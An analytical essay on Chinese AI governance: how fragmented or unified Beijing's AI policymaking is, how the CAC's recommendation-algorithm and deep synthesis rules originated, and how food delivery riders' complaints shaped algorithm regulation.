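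Even so, the military, the NDRC and the agency that supervises state-owned companies did not appear to share preferences about reforming the dozen or so conglomerates that dominate Chinese defence production. Lim thought it was too early to say whether fragmentation had ended, and raised the possibility that Beijing deliberately leaves local governments some freedom because it wants their initiative. Weak control and deliberate delegation look much the same from outside, so the matter is hard to settle by observation.

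Bartley proposes a hybrid model that depends on the technology and the date. Decentralised bargaining continues where growth and market incentives dominate, but the Party takes central control of technologies it classes as strategically vital, such as semiconductors, advanced computing and AI, and makes companies and research institutes comply. Bartley argues that decentralisation worked as long as Chinese companies could buy what they needed abroad. China had aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but by 2024 estimates put the figure at 30%. When the United States restricted exports, industry and local subsidies couldn't make up the shortfall, so central planners stepped in. Bartley calls this securitisation and concludes that neither fragmented authoritarianism nor the unitary-actor model is enough on its own to describe Chinese AI.

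The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the date is weak. Bartley writes that the shift came "only since 2022" and cites two documents in which the government promised more central coordination. One, a plan for data centres, is from July 2021, and the other is from August 2022. Both came after American measures against companies such as Huawei but before Washington's sweeping chip controls of October 2022, so neither can be a response to those controls. They also don't show that the promised coordination happened. Xi's complaint about reckless local investment in July 2025 suggests that he wanted more control than he had.

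Chip purchases are better evidence for Bartley. After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made Chinese companies ask permission to buy them. Graylin reported in spring 2026 that Nvidia had apparently sold none. Chinese labs were short of computing power, but Beijing put its own wishes about chips ahead of theirs.

Others divide the roles of the state and the market differently. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) argues that an official slogan describes the arrangement best: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans the power supply, data centre sites and the training of engineers, and guarantees a minimum level of demand for Chinese chips. Companies then compete under these conditions. Yu calls this "managed pluralism". Wu (2025) prefers the term "techno-federalism" and counts local governments as a third power alongside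 the central government and the market. If Yu is right, an analyst can safely treat China as something close to one actor when forecasting its supply of electricity and chips, but less safely when forecasting which models Chinese companies will build and whether they will give them away.

Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick come closest to treating China as a single actor. Their *Beyond Fragmentation*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes Xi's system as "flexible authoritarianism". Leaders set broad goals, and ministries, state firms and even private companies pursue them as they see fit within unwritten "bounds of the permissible". The Party disciplines or replaces anyone who oversteps. One of their examples is CEFC, a private company that was supposed to promote Chinese interests in the Czech Republic. Its senior figures were accused of corruption and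 the company failed to finance investments it had agreed to, so the Party removed those figures and gave the company's role to a state-owned firm.

Taylor and Garlick developed this idea for foreign policy, using evidence about islands, energy and overseas investment. Their theory would be hard to disprove in AI as well as in foreign policy, because they hold that when China looks inconsistent, this is often deliberate and meant to disorientate rivals. Both consistent and inconsistent behaviour could then count as evidence of a plan. They see the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, as strategy from the top, while Zeng sees local and commercial interests scrambling for resources.

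### The claim that China is not racing

The argument that China is not racing towards AGI is often mistaken for the argument that China is many actors, but it corrects only the goal attributed to China and still treats the country as a single actor. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, its leaders had not made it a national target, and nobody had found signs of a giant state project to build it. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings gave Congress much the same account of Chinese policymakers' goals in April 2026.

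The AI+ plan does not mention AGI, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument. The 2026 five-year plan complicates their argument a little because it promises to explore paths to general AI. The Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" more literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as Transformer notes, so the drafters might have meant a machine that outthinks people or just software with many uses. The wording about exploring paths also fits the disagreement among Chinese scientists about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

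Alibaba and DeepSeek, both based in Hangzhou, may well be racing for AGI while the State Council is not. The heads of both companies, and of Zhipu, have talked about pursuing AGI. Transformer points out that these companies have far less money than their American rivals: Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a favorable example for this argument. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

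In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still saw no obvious sign in October, "at any rate in public", that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also noted that neither country had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but they think American talk of a race could push China into one. The warning in *Qiushi* a month later about AI threatening human survival suggests that some in the Party take very powerful AI seriously, though as a danger.

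The agreement among these three assessments partly reflects one researcher's reading. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote both the piece in The Wire China and the research paper on which the Transformer article draws.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in the passage they quote, saying that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted the race story almost entirely by themselves. Some of them benefited from it. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. When California considered a bill requiring developers to safety-test powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

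A motive doesn't make a claim false, and both Transformer and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of the people telling this story believe it. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to past groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison fits claims about what is going on inside American labs, but it fits claims about Beijing's intentions less well, because an American AI company has little private information about those intentions to exaggerate. Its claims about China have to rest on evidence such as budgets, chip purchases and official documents, much of which other people can check.

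### Where the positions part

These writers disagree on four questions, and answering one doesn't commit a writer to any answer on the others. The table shows the two ends of each dispute in simplified form.

| Question | If China acts as one | If China is many actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the rules? | Leaders decide on the content and agencies write it down | Agencies, scholars and companies supply the content and leaders approve it |
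| Does the public count? | Public anger matters when the leaders decide that it does | Journalists and campaigners can change a rule by winning over one agency |
| Does the centre control those below? | Provinces and companies change course when Beijing does | They relabel what they were doing and carry on until someone checks |
| Does any of this change strategy? | A threat or an offer to the leadership is enough | It depends on who in China could carry out what the leaders agree to |

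Bartley would answer the question about control differently for chips and shopping apps. Taylor and Garlick would say that the centre has control, but that this shows only when somebody goes beyond what it allows. One could also think that scholars write most of the rules and that every company obeys them.

The question about strategy is the least settled, because even critics of the single-actor picture return to that picture when they give advice. Graylin insists that Chinese AI is no monolith, then suggests that Washington treat much of the contest as a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each therefore goes after the stag only if confident that the other will too. Graylin's two hunters are the United States and China. If China is really several ministries, 31 provincial governments and many companies, each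 pursuing its own interests, Graylin needs to explain who could commit China to cooperating and who would make the rest comply. If treating China as one player is good enough for this purpose, its internal divisions matter less than Graylin suggests.

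## Who made the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

Between August 2021 and November 2022, China's internet regulator, the CAC, produced two of the world's first binding regulations on AI. One covers recommendation algorithms, and the other covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, sound and video, including deepfakes. If China makes policy as a single actor, the leadership should have decided the content of these rules, and the agencies should only have written it down.

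In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) started from the finished regulations and traced their terms and clauses back through state media, official documents and conversations with people who had advised the drafters. Much of the history rests on his work alone. Readers can check parts of it against the published drafts and the CAC's explanations, which support his account of what happened better than his account of why it happened.

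### The news app without an editor

Toutiao is a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. Its software chooses stories based on each reader's interests, and by 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao was a neutral platform that should not try to teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year, Xi Jinping had told official media that their surname must be "the Party". On 23 December the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, ran an editorial that didn't name Toutiao but insisted that an age of algorithms needs editors-in-chief more than ever.

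In September 2017 the newspaper's website openly attacked Toutiao in three articles on three consecutive days. The articles blamed recommendation algorithms for spreading vulgar content, trapping readers in an "information cocoon" and harming content creators. The last article called on the government to improve its regulations. Part of this vocabulary was American. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translates Chinese policy writing. One commentary in its collection, *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, credits the cocoon idea to the Harvard professor Cass Sunstein's book *Infotopia* (2006).

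In December 2017, after the articles appeared, the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers and rebuked them for vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its feed of social news with a "New Era Channel", named after one of Xi's slogans. In April 2018 the CAC and the National Radio and Television Administration, which regulates broadcasting, each summoned the company separately. The CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned another ByteDance app, Neihan Duanzi, which people used to share jokes. Zhang apologised publicly and promised to align his algorithms with national values.

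Two agencies that punish the same company within days may be competing for authority over a new field, or they may both be responding to a signal from above. In this case the People's Daily had sent such a signal. Toutiao had faults, including misleading medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the Party's main worry was losing control over which stories people see. Since 1949 the Party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao left that decision to software. The single-actor model explains this episode well, because the Party had a settled goal, its newspaper announced it, and officials acted on it.

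### Face Change Bro and Zao

Deepfakes came to officials' attention in a different way. In February 2019 an internet user who called himself Face Change Bro posted a clip from *Legend of the Condor Heroes*, a 1994 television drama. He had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip spread quickly, and people argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He took it down and apologised within two days.

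At the time, a subcommittee of the national legislature was working on China's new civil code. In April it announced an amendment that banned people from using information technology to fake someone's likeness, explaining that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with problems such as face-swapping. Sheehan cites the amendment as an example of how fast the state can respond, and it did come quickly, two months after the video. But the legislature passed the finished code only in May 2020, and the clause had no legal force until the code took effect in January 2021, almost two years after the video.

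In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days of its release. Users and journalists worried about privacy and misinformation, and reporters asked the CAC's deputy director about the app. In November the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned using deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, to make or spread fake news, and required conspicuous labels on "false audiovisual information". Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hasty response to Zao. It left unclear which apps it covered and what a label should look like. One analysis on the CAC's website praised the rule for meeting "the urgent demands of the broad masses of people".

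Sheehan concludes that concern about controlling online content prompted both regulations. The evidence is strong for Toutiao but weaker for deepfakes. In August 2018, six months before Face Change Bro, state media had written about detecting fake videos, but Sheehan himself says deepfakes first emerged as a threat to privacy and to people's rights over their own likeness. The first legal response protected people whose faces were used in deepfakes. False information became the main concern when the CAC, which polices content, took over the issue.

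### From complaint to regulation

Sheehan sorts the influences on Chinese AI rules into a four-layer "policy funnel". The top layer is real-world events that create a problem, such as the rise of Toutiao or the release of Zao. The second is Xi's worldview and Party ideology, which determine whether officials see an event as a problem and, if so, what kind. The third is the "world of ideas", where scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions. At the bottom, Party and government agencies turn some of those solutions into binding rules.

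Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI rules took place in the lower two layers of his funnel, but he allows for ideas to move back and forth between all four. That makes the funnel more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting results. Working backwards from a finished regulation also identifies the people whose ideas survived but reveals much less about the proposals that officials rejected, so his method probably makes outsiders look more influential than they were.

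The CAC began preparing for proper regulations in early 2019, when it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the committee, so the CAC learned about the subject partly from another ministry's experts. In its first year the committee drafted a pledge in which companies promised to respect users' choices and spread "a positive and healthy online culture". It also designed a certificate for news recommendation systems and asked companies to describe software that makes or detects deepfakes. In December 2019 the CAC told platforms, in a broad rule on online content, to use their algorithms to promote "positive" material, but it said little about how.

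In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published a five-year outline for building a law-based society. In a section on internet law, the Committee called for rules on new technologies such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The CAC, in the explanatory note to its draft deep synthesis regulation, presented the regulation as a way of carrying out the Central Committee's decision. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, includes the note in Chinese below its *Translation* (2022) of the draft.

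Sheehan believes the CAC persuaded the leadership to adopt its topics, and so sees the outline as a success for the CAC. The outline is equally consistent with the leaders choosing the topics themselves and assigning them to the CAC. Either way, in the passage the CAC quotes, the leadership calls for rules on the two technologies without specifying their content. It may have given further instructions in private, but the public record shows that it chose the subject and left the content to others.

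The process inside the CAC then ran through six steps, as Sheehan reconstructs it:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus writes a draft with the help of outside experts. For both regulations this was apparently the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law.
2. The other bureaus of the CAC comment.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment.
4. The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments from companies, experts and the public.
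5. The ministries comment again on a revised version.
6. The CAC publishes the final text, sometimes jointly with other agencies.

The drafters may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some to write parts of the text. The CAC relies on these experts because it knows how to control content but has less expertise in AI and the law around it. Its explanatory note supports this part of Sheehan's account. Officials visited companies, research institutes and universities, studied how other countries regulate the technology, and held seminars where technical and legal specialists debated the rule's structure and details. The CAC doesn't name any of the companies or specialists in the note, so readers can't tell from it whose advice the officials took.

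### What changed between the drafts of the algorithm rule

The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021 and gave the public a month to comment. The final version came into force on 1 March 2022. It requires platforms to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to show suitable material in prominent places such as home pages, popular-search lists and pop-up windows. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags platforms use to profile them. Platforms may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction, or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. One article of the rules protects the pay and rest of workers whose work is assigned by software.

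DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the draft and its *Translation* (2022) of the final text show what changed in the four months between the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | No "improper competition" or "self-preferencing" | No improper competition, monopolistic acts or unreasonable restrictions on other providers |
| User profiles | No discriminatory or biased tags | This ban is gone |
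| Users whom an algorithm seriously affects | May demand an explanation and a remedy | Provider must explain and bear liability under existing law |
| Breaking up runs of similar content | Required | Encouraged |
| News | No separate article | Permit required; no fake news made by algorithms |
| Highest fixed fine | 30,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan (about $16,000) |

The CAC issued the draft alone, and its three co-signatories joined only for the final text. Sheehan thinks the article on monopolies most likely came from SAMR, which was then running its campaign against the big platforms. Graham Webster, who summarised the changes for DigiChina, also thought the article probably reflected SAMR's role. Neither cites direct evidence that SAMR asked for it. Both appear to reason from SAMR's signature on the final text and the subject of the article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent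 accounts would be.

The change was also smaller than it appears, because the draft had already banned improper competition. The draft had also singled out self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products above its rivals'. The final text extends the ban to monopolistic acts but no longer mentions self-preferencing. If SAMR wrote the new article, it either gave up that specific prohibition or thought the general wording covered it.

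Platforms had reason to welcome some of the other changes, such as dropping the ban on biased tags and the user's right to demand a remedy. Making variety in people's feeds optional also helped them, even though the People's Daily had complained about the "information cocoon". The texts don't show who asked for these changes. But officials did not weaken the clauses on mainstream values and hot-search lists, so if companies won concessions, they won them on points that mattered less to the Party.

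Chinese commentators on the rule described a similar mix of motives. One commentary translated by CSIS quotes the CAC's official explanation, which lists threats to "ideological security, social fairness, and the lawful rights and interests of internet users". CSIS's *Regulating Algorithmic Recommendation*, a legal commentary, calls the rule a "positive response" to an issue of widespread concern. These writers support Sheehan's account of the rule's aims, but they were praising a finished policy, and their remarks don't establish which agency or company was behind a particular clause.

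### Tencent and the name of the deepfake rule

Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and a large games business, and it expected to use AI-generated media in many of them. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, the Tencent Research Institute, published a report on AI-generated content. The report said that describing all such content as deepfakes was "amateur and unscientific" and proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis". It described uses in entertainment, education and health care, and it acknowledged the dangers of fraud and election interference but advised governments not to rush to regulate.

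Tencent made the same case elsewhere. In July 2020, Tencent Research Institute's *"AI Deep Synthesis" Enters the Civil Code for the First Time* applied the new term to the clause that had followed the Face Change Bro affair. The same month, MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* reported on a separate Tencent white paper that urged regulators to "be prudent" and defended deepfake technology as highly creative. These documents confirm, independently of Sheehan, that Tencent was campaigning to make the technology respectable.

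Sheehan found that the term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's May report. The Central Committee still used "deepfakes" in its December 2020 request. In January 2022, the CAC put "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft, and its explanatory note uses "deepfakes" only when quoting the Central Committee. How the term changed is unknown. Tencent's lobbyists may have asked for "deep synthesis", or the drafters may have adopted it because experts were already using it.

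Sheehan also suggests that the report may have backfired. Regulators had been thinking mainly about face-swapping, and Tencent, eager to show how useful the technology was, drew their attention to many other kinds of AI-generated media. The CAC's draft covered text, speech, music, images, video and virtual scenes. It also listed question-and-answer dialogues, ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

Some evidence counts against this theory. According to the CAC's note, existing rules, including the November 2019 one, already covered audio and video made with deep learning and virtual reality, so the CAC had looked beyond face-swapping before Tencent published anything. The August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms also covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms, without using Tencent's term. Tencent's report may have helped to bring in text and to make a broad category seem natural, but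 the CAC was moving in that direction anyway. The evidence that Tencent influenced the rule's name is much stronger than the evidence that it widened the rule's scope.

The CAC approved the final deep synthesis rule on 3 November 2022 and issued it on 25 November with the agreement of the MIIT and the police ministry. The rule, listed in the AI law database AGORA as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires companies to check users' real identities, review both what users type in and what the AI produces, and keep records. A service that edits faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person they are editing. Companies must also assess the security risks of tools that edit faces or voices, and of tools that could generate material affecting national security or "the nation's image".

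The CAC again relaxed some of its demands after consultation. The draft required a prominent label on all chatbot writing, synthetic voices and generated faces, but the final text requires one only where the content "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The draft also made all providers file with the CAC, while the final text limits the main filing duty to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The final text dropped the fixed fines and left penalties to other laws. The CAC and its partners also added bans on fake news and on removing labels, and they added image generation to the named technologies. Tencent would have liked the narrower labelling duty, but so would every other company that planned to sell AI-generated media.

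### The algorithm registry

Both regulations rely on the algorithm registry, which attracted little attention at first. It is an online filing system for algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". These phrases are vague, and the first filings the CAC published, in August 2022, ranged from search filters to an app with parenting tips. Some companies had to file more than five times for one app because each algorithm needed its own entry.

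A company has ten working days after launching a service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and a description for publication. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has thirty working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the company must display in its app or on its website. The public can read a short, non-technical description, while the CAC receives more detail. Its user manual for the system asks companies to list the algorithm's training datasets and to state whether the input data includes biometric information, such as faces.

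Regulators can find it easier to collect technical information than to understand it. Sheehan describes a Wall Street Journal report on a meeting where CAC officials showed so little understanding of the technical details that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors.

On paper, the registry is only a record, since companies file after launch and officials must accept complete documents. In 2023, as chatbots spread and China adopted a separate rule on generative AI, officials began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, though the filing provisions had not changed. In October 2023, a standards body proposed specific tests for a model to pass before registration. Under the proposal, less than 4% of the content in each training dataset could be objectionable, and the model had to answer more than 90% of sensitive prompts acceptably. The CAC was doing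 more than the published rule required, whereas people who doubt that Beijing's orders are carried out usually have in mind officials who do less. A company that read only that rule would have misjudged what it had to do.

The registry has several possible origins. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms. That directory helps citizens monitor the algorithms public agencies use, whereas China's registry covers companies' algorithms. Administrative habit alone may explain the registry. Chinese authorities keep registers of building projects, books and the colours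 of cars, and the CAC had set up one for blockchain services in 2019. Liu's proposal and the New York example may have helped with the design, or given officials arguments for a registry they were already inclined to create.

### The labelling duty

The requirement to label AI-generated content has survived from the hurried 2019 rule to the present, and it has become more exact each time.

| Rule | In force | Labelling duty | Issued by |
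| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online audio and video | January 2020 | Conspicuous label on "false" sound or video made with deep learning | CAC, culture ministry, broadcasting regulator |
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Platforms that find unlabelled AI-generated material must label it before it spreads further | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, SAMR |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Unobtrusive mark on all output; visible label where it may mislead the public | CAC, MIIT, police ministry |
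| AI-generated content labelling | September 2025 | Visible label where it may mislead, and a hidden one in the file's data; platforms must check | CAC, MIIT, police ministry, broadcasting regulator |

The four agencies published the labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. The rules build on the deep synthesis regulation's list of cases that need a visible label and specify where each label goes. A video, for example, must carry one on its opening frame. The hidden label identifies the company that produced the file and gives the file a reference number. A binding national standard sets out the format, which removes much of the vagueness of the 2019 rules.

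The largest change concerns the platforms where people share content. A platform must check each file a user uploads for the hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform says it may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Users may still ask an AI company for a copy without a visible label, and the company can agree if it tells them they must label the content themselves and keeps a record for at least six months.

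This compromise leaves a gap, because someone who intends to deceive people can ask for an unlabelled copy, remove the hidden label and declare nothing. That breaks the rules, but a platform can act only if it detects the fake. On 1 September 2026, a year after the labelling rules took effect, the Liaowang Institute of the state news agency Xinhua published an article by Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo, two researchers linked to Fudan University. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026), they warned that deepfakes were becoming a major risk to public information and individual rights. They also proposed ways to govern deepfakes.

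## How delivery workers' complaints reached algorithm regulation

Article 20 of the rules on recommendation algorithms protects workers who get their tasks from software. Sheehan saw no clear connection between this article and the CAC's usual concerns, and traced it to China's food delivery workers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, put the number of these workers at 6 million. Two companies, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me, controlled almost 98% of the food delivery market.

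### How dispatch software ran the riders' day

In 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu ("People") published a long investigation of food delivery software, available in English as Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). When a customer places an order, Meituan's system looks for the closest rider with the most direct route and usually gives that rider a batch of three to five orders. A rider with five orders has ten stops, which can be made in 113,400 possible sequences (10! ÷ 2⁵) if each pick-up comes before its delivery. The software therefore sets the sequence, and the rider follows it.

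The software also sets a deadline for each order. A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders complained that the software measured distance in a straight line, or gave them walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. One rider in Guizhou showed the magazine a screenshot of a route that ran against the traffic for nearly two kilometres.

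Pay depended on meeting the deadlines. Riders attached to a delivery station had fixed shifts and minimum pay, but lost money for late deliveries. If a rider was late with more than about 3% of orders, the whole station could lose part of its fee, so managers pressured slow riders. Freelance riders could choose their orders but lost half the fee if they were a minute late. The platform did not formally employ either group.

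Riders coped with delivery deadlines by speeding, running red lights and riding the wrong way. One Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called this behaviour an "inverse algorithm". It also helped to shorten later deadlines, because the software learned from completed trips, including those that riders had finished faster by breaking the law.

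Managers' decisions also affected riders' working conditions. Meituan's system stopped assigning orders to a rider who already had 12, but in heavy rain station managers could add more by hand, up to 26. In 2017 Meituan's engineers reported that better software let four riders do the work of five. Deadlines got shorter, although people at the company could have used some of that gain to lengthen them.

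### The article and the outcry

Sociologists had been studying the riders for years before the public took notice. Sun began in 2017 and had contacted nearly a hundred of them by 2020. In Wuhan, Zheng Guanghuai's team found that monthly earnings of 10,000 yuan had drawn many people into the job, but few riders earned that much once the platforms stopped subsidising deliveries and more riders joined. A 2018 survey of Beijing riders found that they worked an average of 11.4 hours a day.

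Renwu's reporters investigated for half a year and drew heavily on this research. They also quoted police figures, including one showing that a delivery rider was killed or hurt in Shanghai roughly every two days in the first half of 2017. Such figures can't separate the effect of shorter deadlines from that of having more riders on the road. Sun told the magazine that the deadlines were the most important cause.

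The article appeared on 8 September 2020 and drew more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month. Bai Yansong, one of state television's best-known anchors, called on the platforms to treat riders as people, not machines. The companies responded within a day. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time" and promised longer deadlines in bad weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers agree to wait a little longer, and critics pointed out that this passed the problem to the customer. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire because the company had withheld 5,000 yuan (about $770) of his pay.

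### From guidance to Article 20

The government acted ten months after the article, when the State Council decided on 7 July 2021 that platforms should consult workers' representatives when writing their rules and algorithms. Eight central bodies, including the official trade union federation, followed with guidance on platform work in general. On 26 July seven agencies, led by SAMR and including the CAC, the NDRC and the police ministry, issued ten points on food delivery. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* translates the ten points in full.

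The seven agencies told platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" but to use a "moderate algorithm", Sheehan and Du's translation of a Chinese term that means roughly "taking the middle". Platforms were also to relax deadlines "appropriately". The agencies gave no formula for either change, but they were more exact about rest. After four hours of continuous deliveries, the app should send a rider no new orders for 20 minutes. Riders doing normal work also had to earn at least the local minimum wage.

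Such guidelines don't bind anyone until officials turn them into regulations, as TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) pointed out. Investors still took them seriously. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value in two days, though the wider crackdown on platforms had also made its shareholders nervous.

The CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms followed a month later and already covered riders, in Article 17 (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2021). Sheehan's 2024 paper is inconsistent on this point. One passage lists the provision, which became Article 20 in the final version, among the additions made after the draft. Another says the draft already protected these workers, as Sheehan and Du had reported in 2022. The draft referred only to workers' "rights and interests",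 while the final text specifies pay, rest and holidays (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

The provision on delivery riders was in the rule before the public consultation opened, so public comments can't have put it there. SAMR can't have demanded it as a condition of signing the final text, although it may have asked for it earlier.

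The eight bodies' July guidance is a more likely source. It lists matters on which platforms must revise their rules and algorithms, including the allocation of orders, the make-up and payment of wages, working time, and rewards and penalties. Draft Article 17 names the same four matters in the same order, using the same Chinese words. The CAC's drafters almost certainly took them from the guidance or from a text that both documents had used.

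Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry were the reason for the provision. They were in a position to know, but they spoke anonymously and afterwards. Their account fits the borrowed wording if the article made riders a political issue, the State Council took it up, and the CAC then wrote the result into a rule it was already drafting. It is much less clear whether the CAC would have acted on the article alone.

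Article 20 is also weaker than many of the rule's other articles because, unlike them, it sets no fine of its own. To punish a breach, officials have to find another law or regulation that covers it.

### What changed for riders

Both companies had to describe their dispatch algorithms in the CAC's registry. Meituan stated that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Ele.me stated that it doesn't use the minimum time and that riders can ask for more time in difficult conditions. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. This is decent evidence that the companies changed their software, but weak evidence that riders got enough time, because the longest of four estimates is still too short if all four come from trips on which riders ran red lights.

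Officials have since returned to the subject again and again.

| Date | Issued by | Main addition for riders | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Seven agencies | No "strictest algorithm"; a 20-minute pause after four hours | Guidance |
| March 2022 (in force) | CAC and three other agencies | Article 20 on pay, rest and holidays | Binding, without its own fine |
| February 2024 | Labour ministry | Limits on working time, agreed with a union or workers' representatives | Guidelines |
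| Late 2024 | CAC and three other agencies | Campaign against abuses in platform algorithms | Enforcement drive |
| December 2025 | SAMR | Deadlines that assume a speed of 15 km/h or less | Recommended standard |
| April 2026 | Central Committee and State Council offices | Workers' right to know about, take part in and choose algorithm rules | Policy guidelines |

The campaign of late 2024 produced the clearest technical change, which the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation described to a member of the city's legislature in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025). Ele.me had replaced fixed delivery times with time windows. It had also removed trips that were clearly too fast or involved traffic violations from its data, so that speeding riders would no longer shorten everyone's deadlines. If Ele.me removed these trips only during the campaign, they had kept affecting its deadlines for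 about three years after the seven agencies told it to stop using the strictest algorithm.

The rules on delivery deadlines are still not binding. Cheng (2025) reported in *New rules for food delivery sector* that Meituan, JD and Taobao had promised to follow the December 2025 standard voluntarily. At 15 km/h a rider covers three kilometres in 12 minutes, and the platforms still decide how much time to add for slow kitchens and crowded lifts. In Shanghai, a trade association's rules, written in 2023 under official guidance, set a minimum of 30 minutes for trips of up to three kilometres. When another legislator asked for an official minimum, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation replied that no national or local law or regulation specifies delivery times (*对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复*, 2026).

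The 30-minute minimum helps on short trips, where one rider had told Renwu of getting 20 minutes for a single kilometre. But on a full three-kilometre trip, platforms can still set a 30-minute limit, eight minutes shorter than the 2018 limit of 38 minutes that helped cause the outcry.

Rest breaks in Shanghai fall well short of the 2021 guidance. According to the same reply, after four hours of continuous deliveries, Taobao's delivery service only reminds riders to take a break. It forces them offline for 20 minutes after 11 hours. The labour ministry's guidelines, reported in Xinhua's *China to better protect rights of workers in platform economy* (23 February 2024), leave companies to agree maximum continuous and daily working times with a union or workers' representatives, instead of setting a number. Once a rider reaches either limit, the app should stop sending orders for a while.

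The main platforms in Shanghai have moved from simple fines for lateness to a points system, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). Meituan scores riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and riders with poor safety scores get fewer orders or have to attend training. Riders who speed to meet a deadline now risk losing work, which is an improvement on a system that punished only lateness. But a low score still costs riders money, and the reason may be harder for them to see than with a fine.

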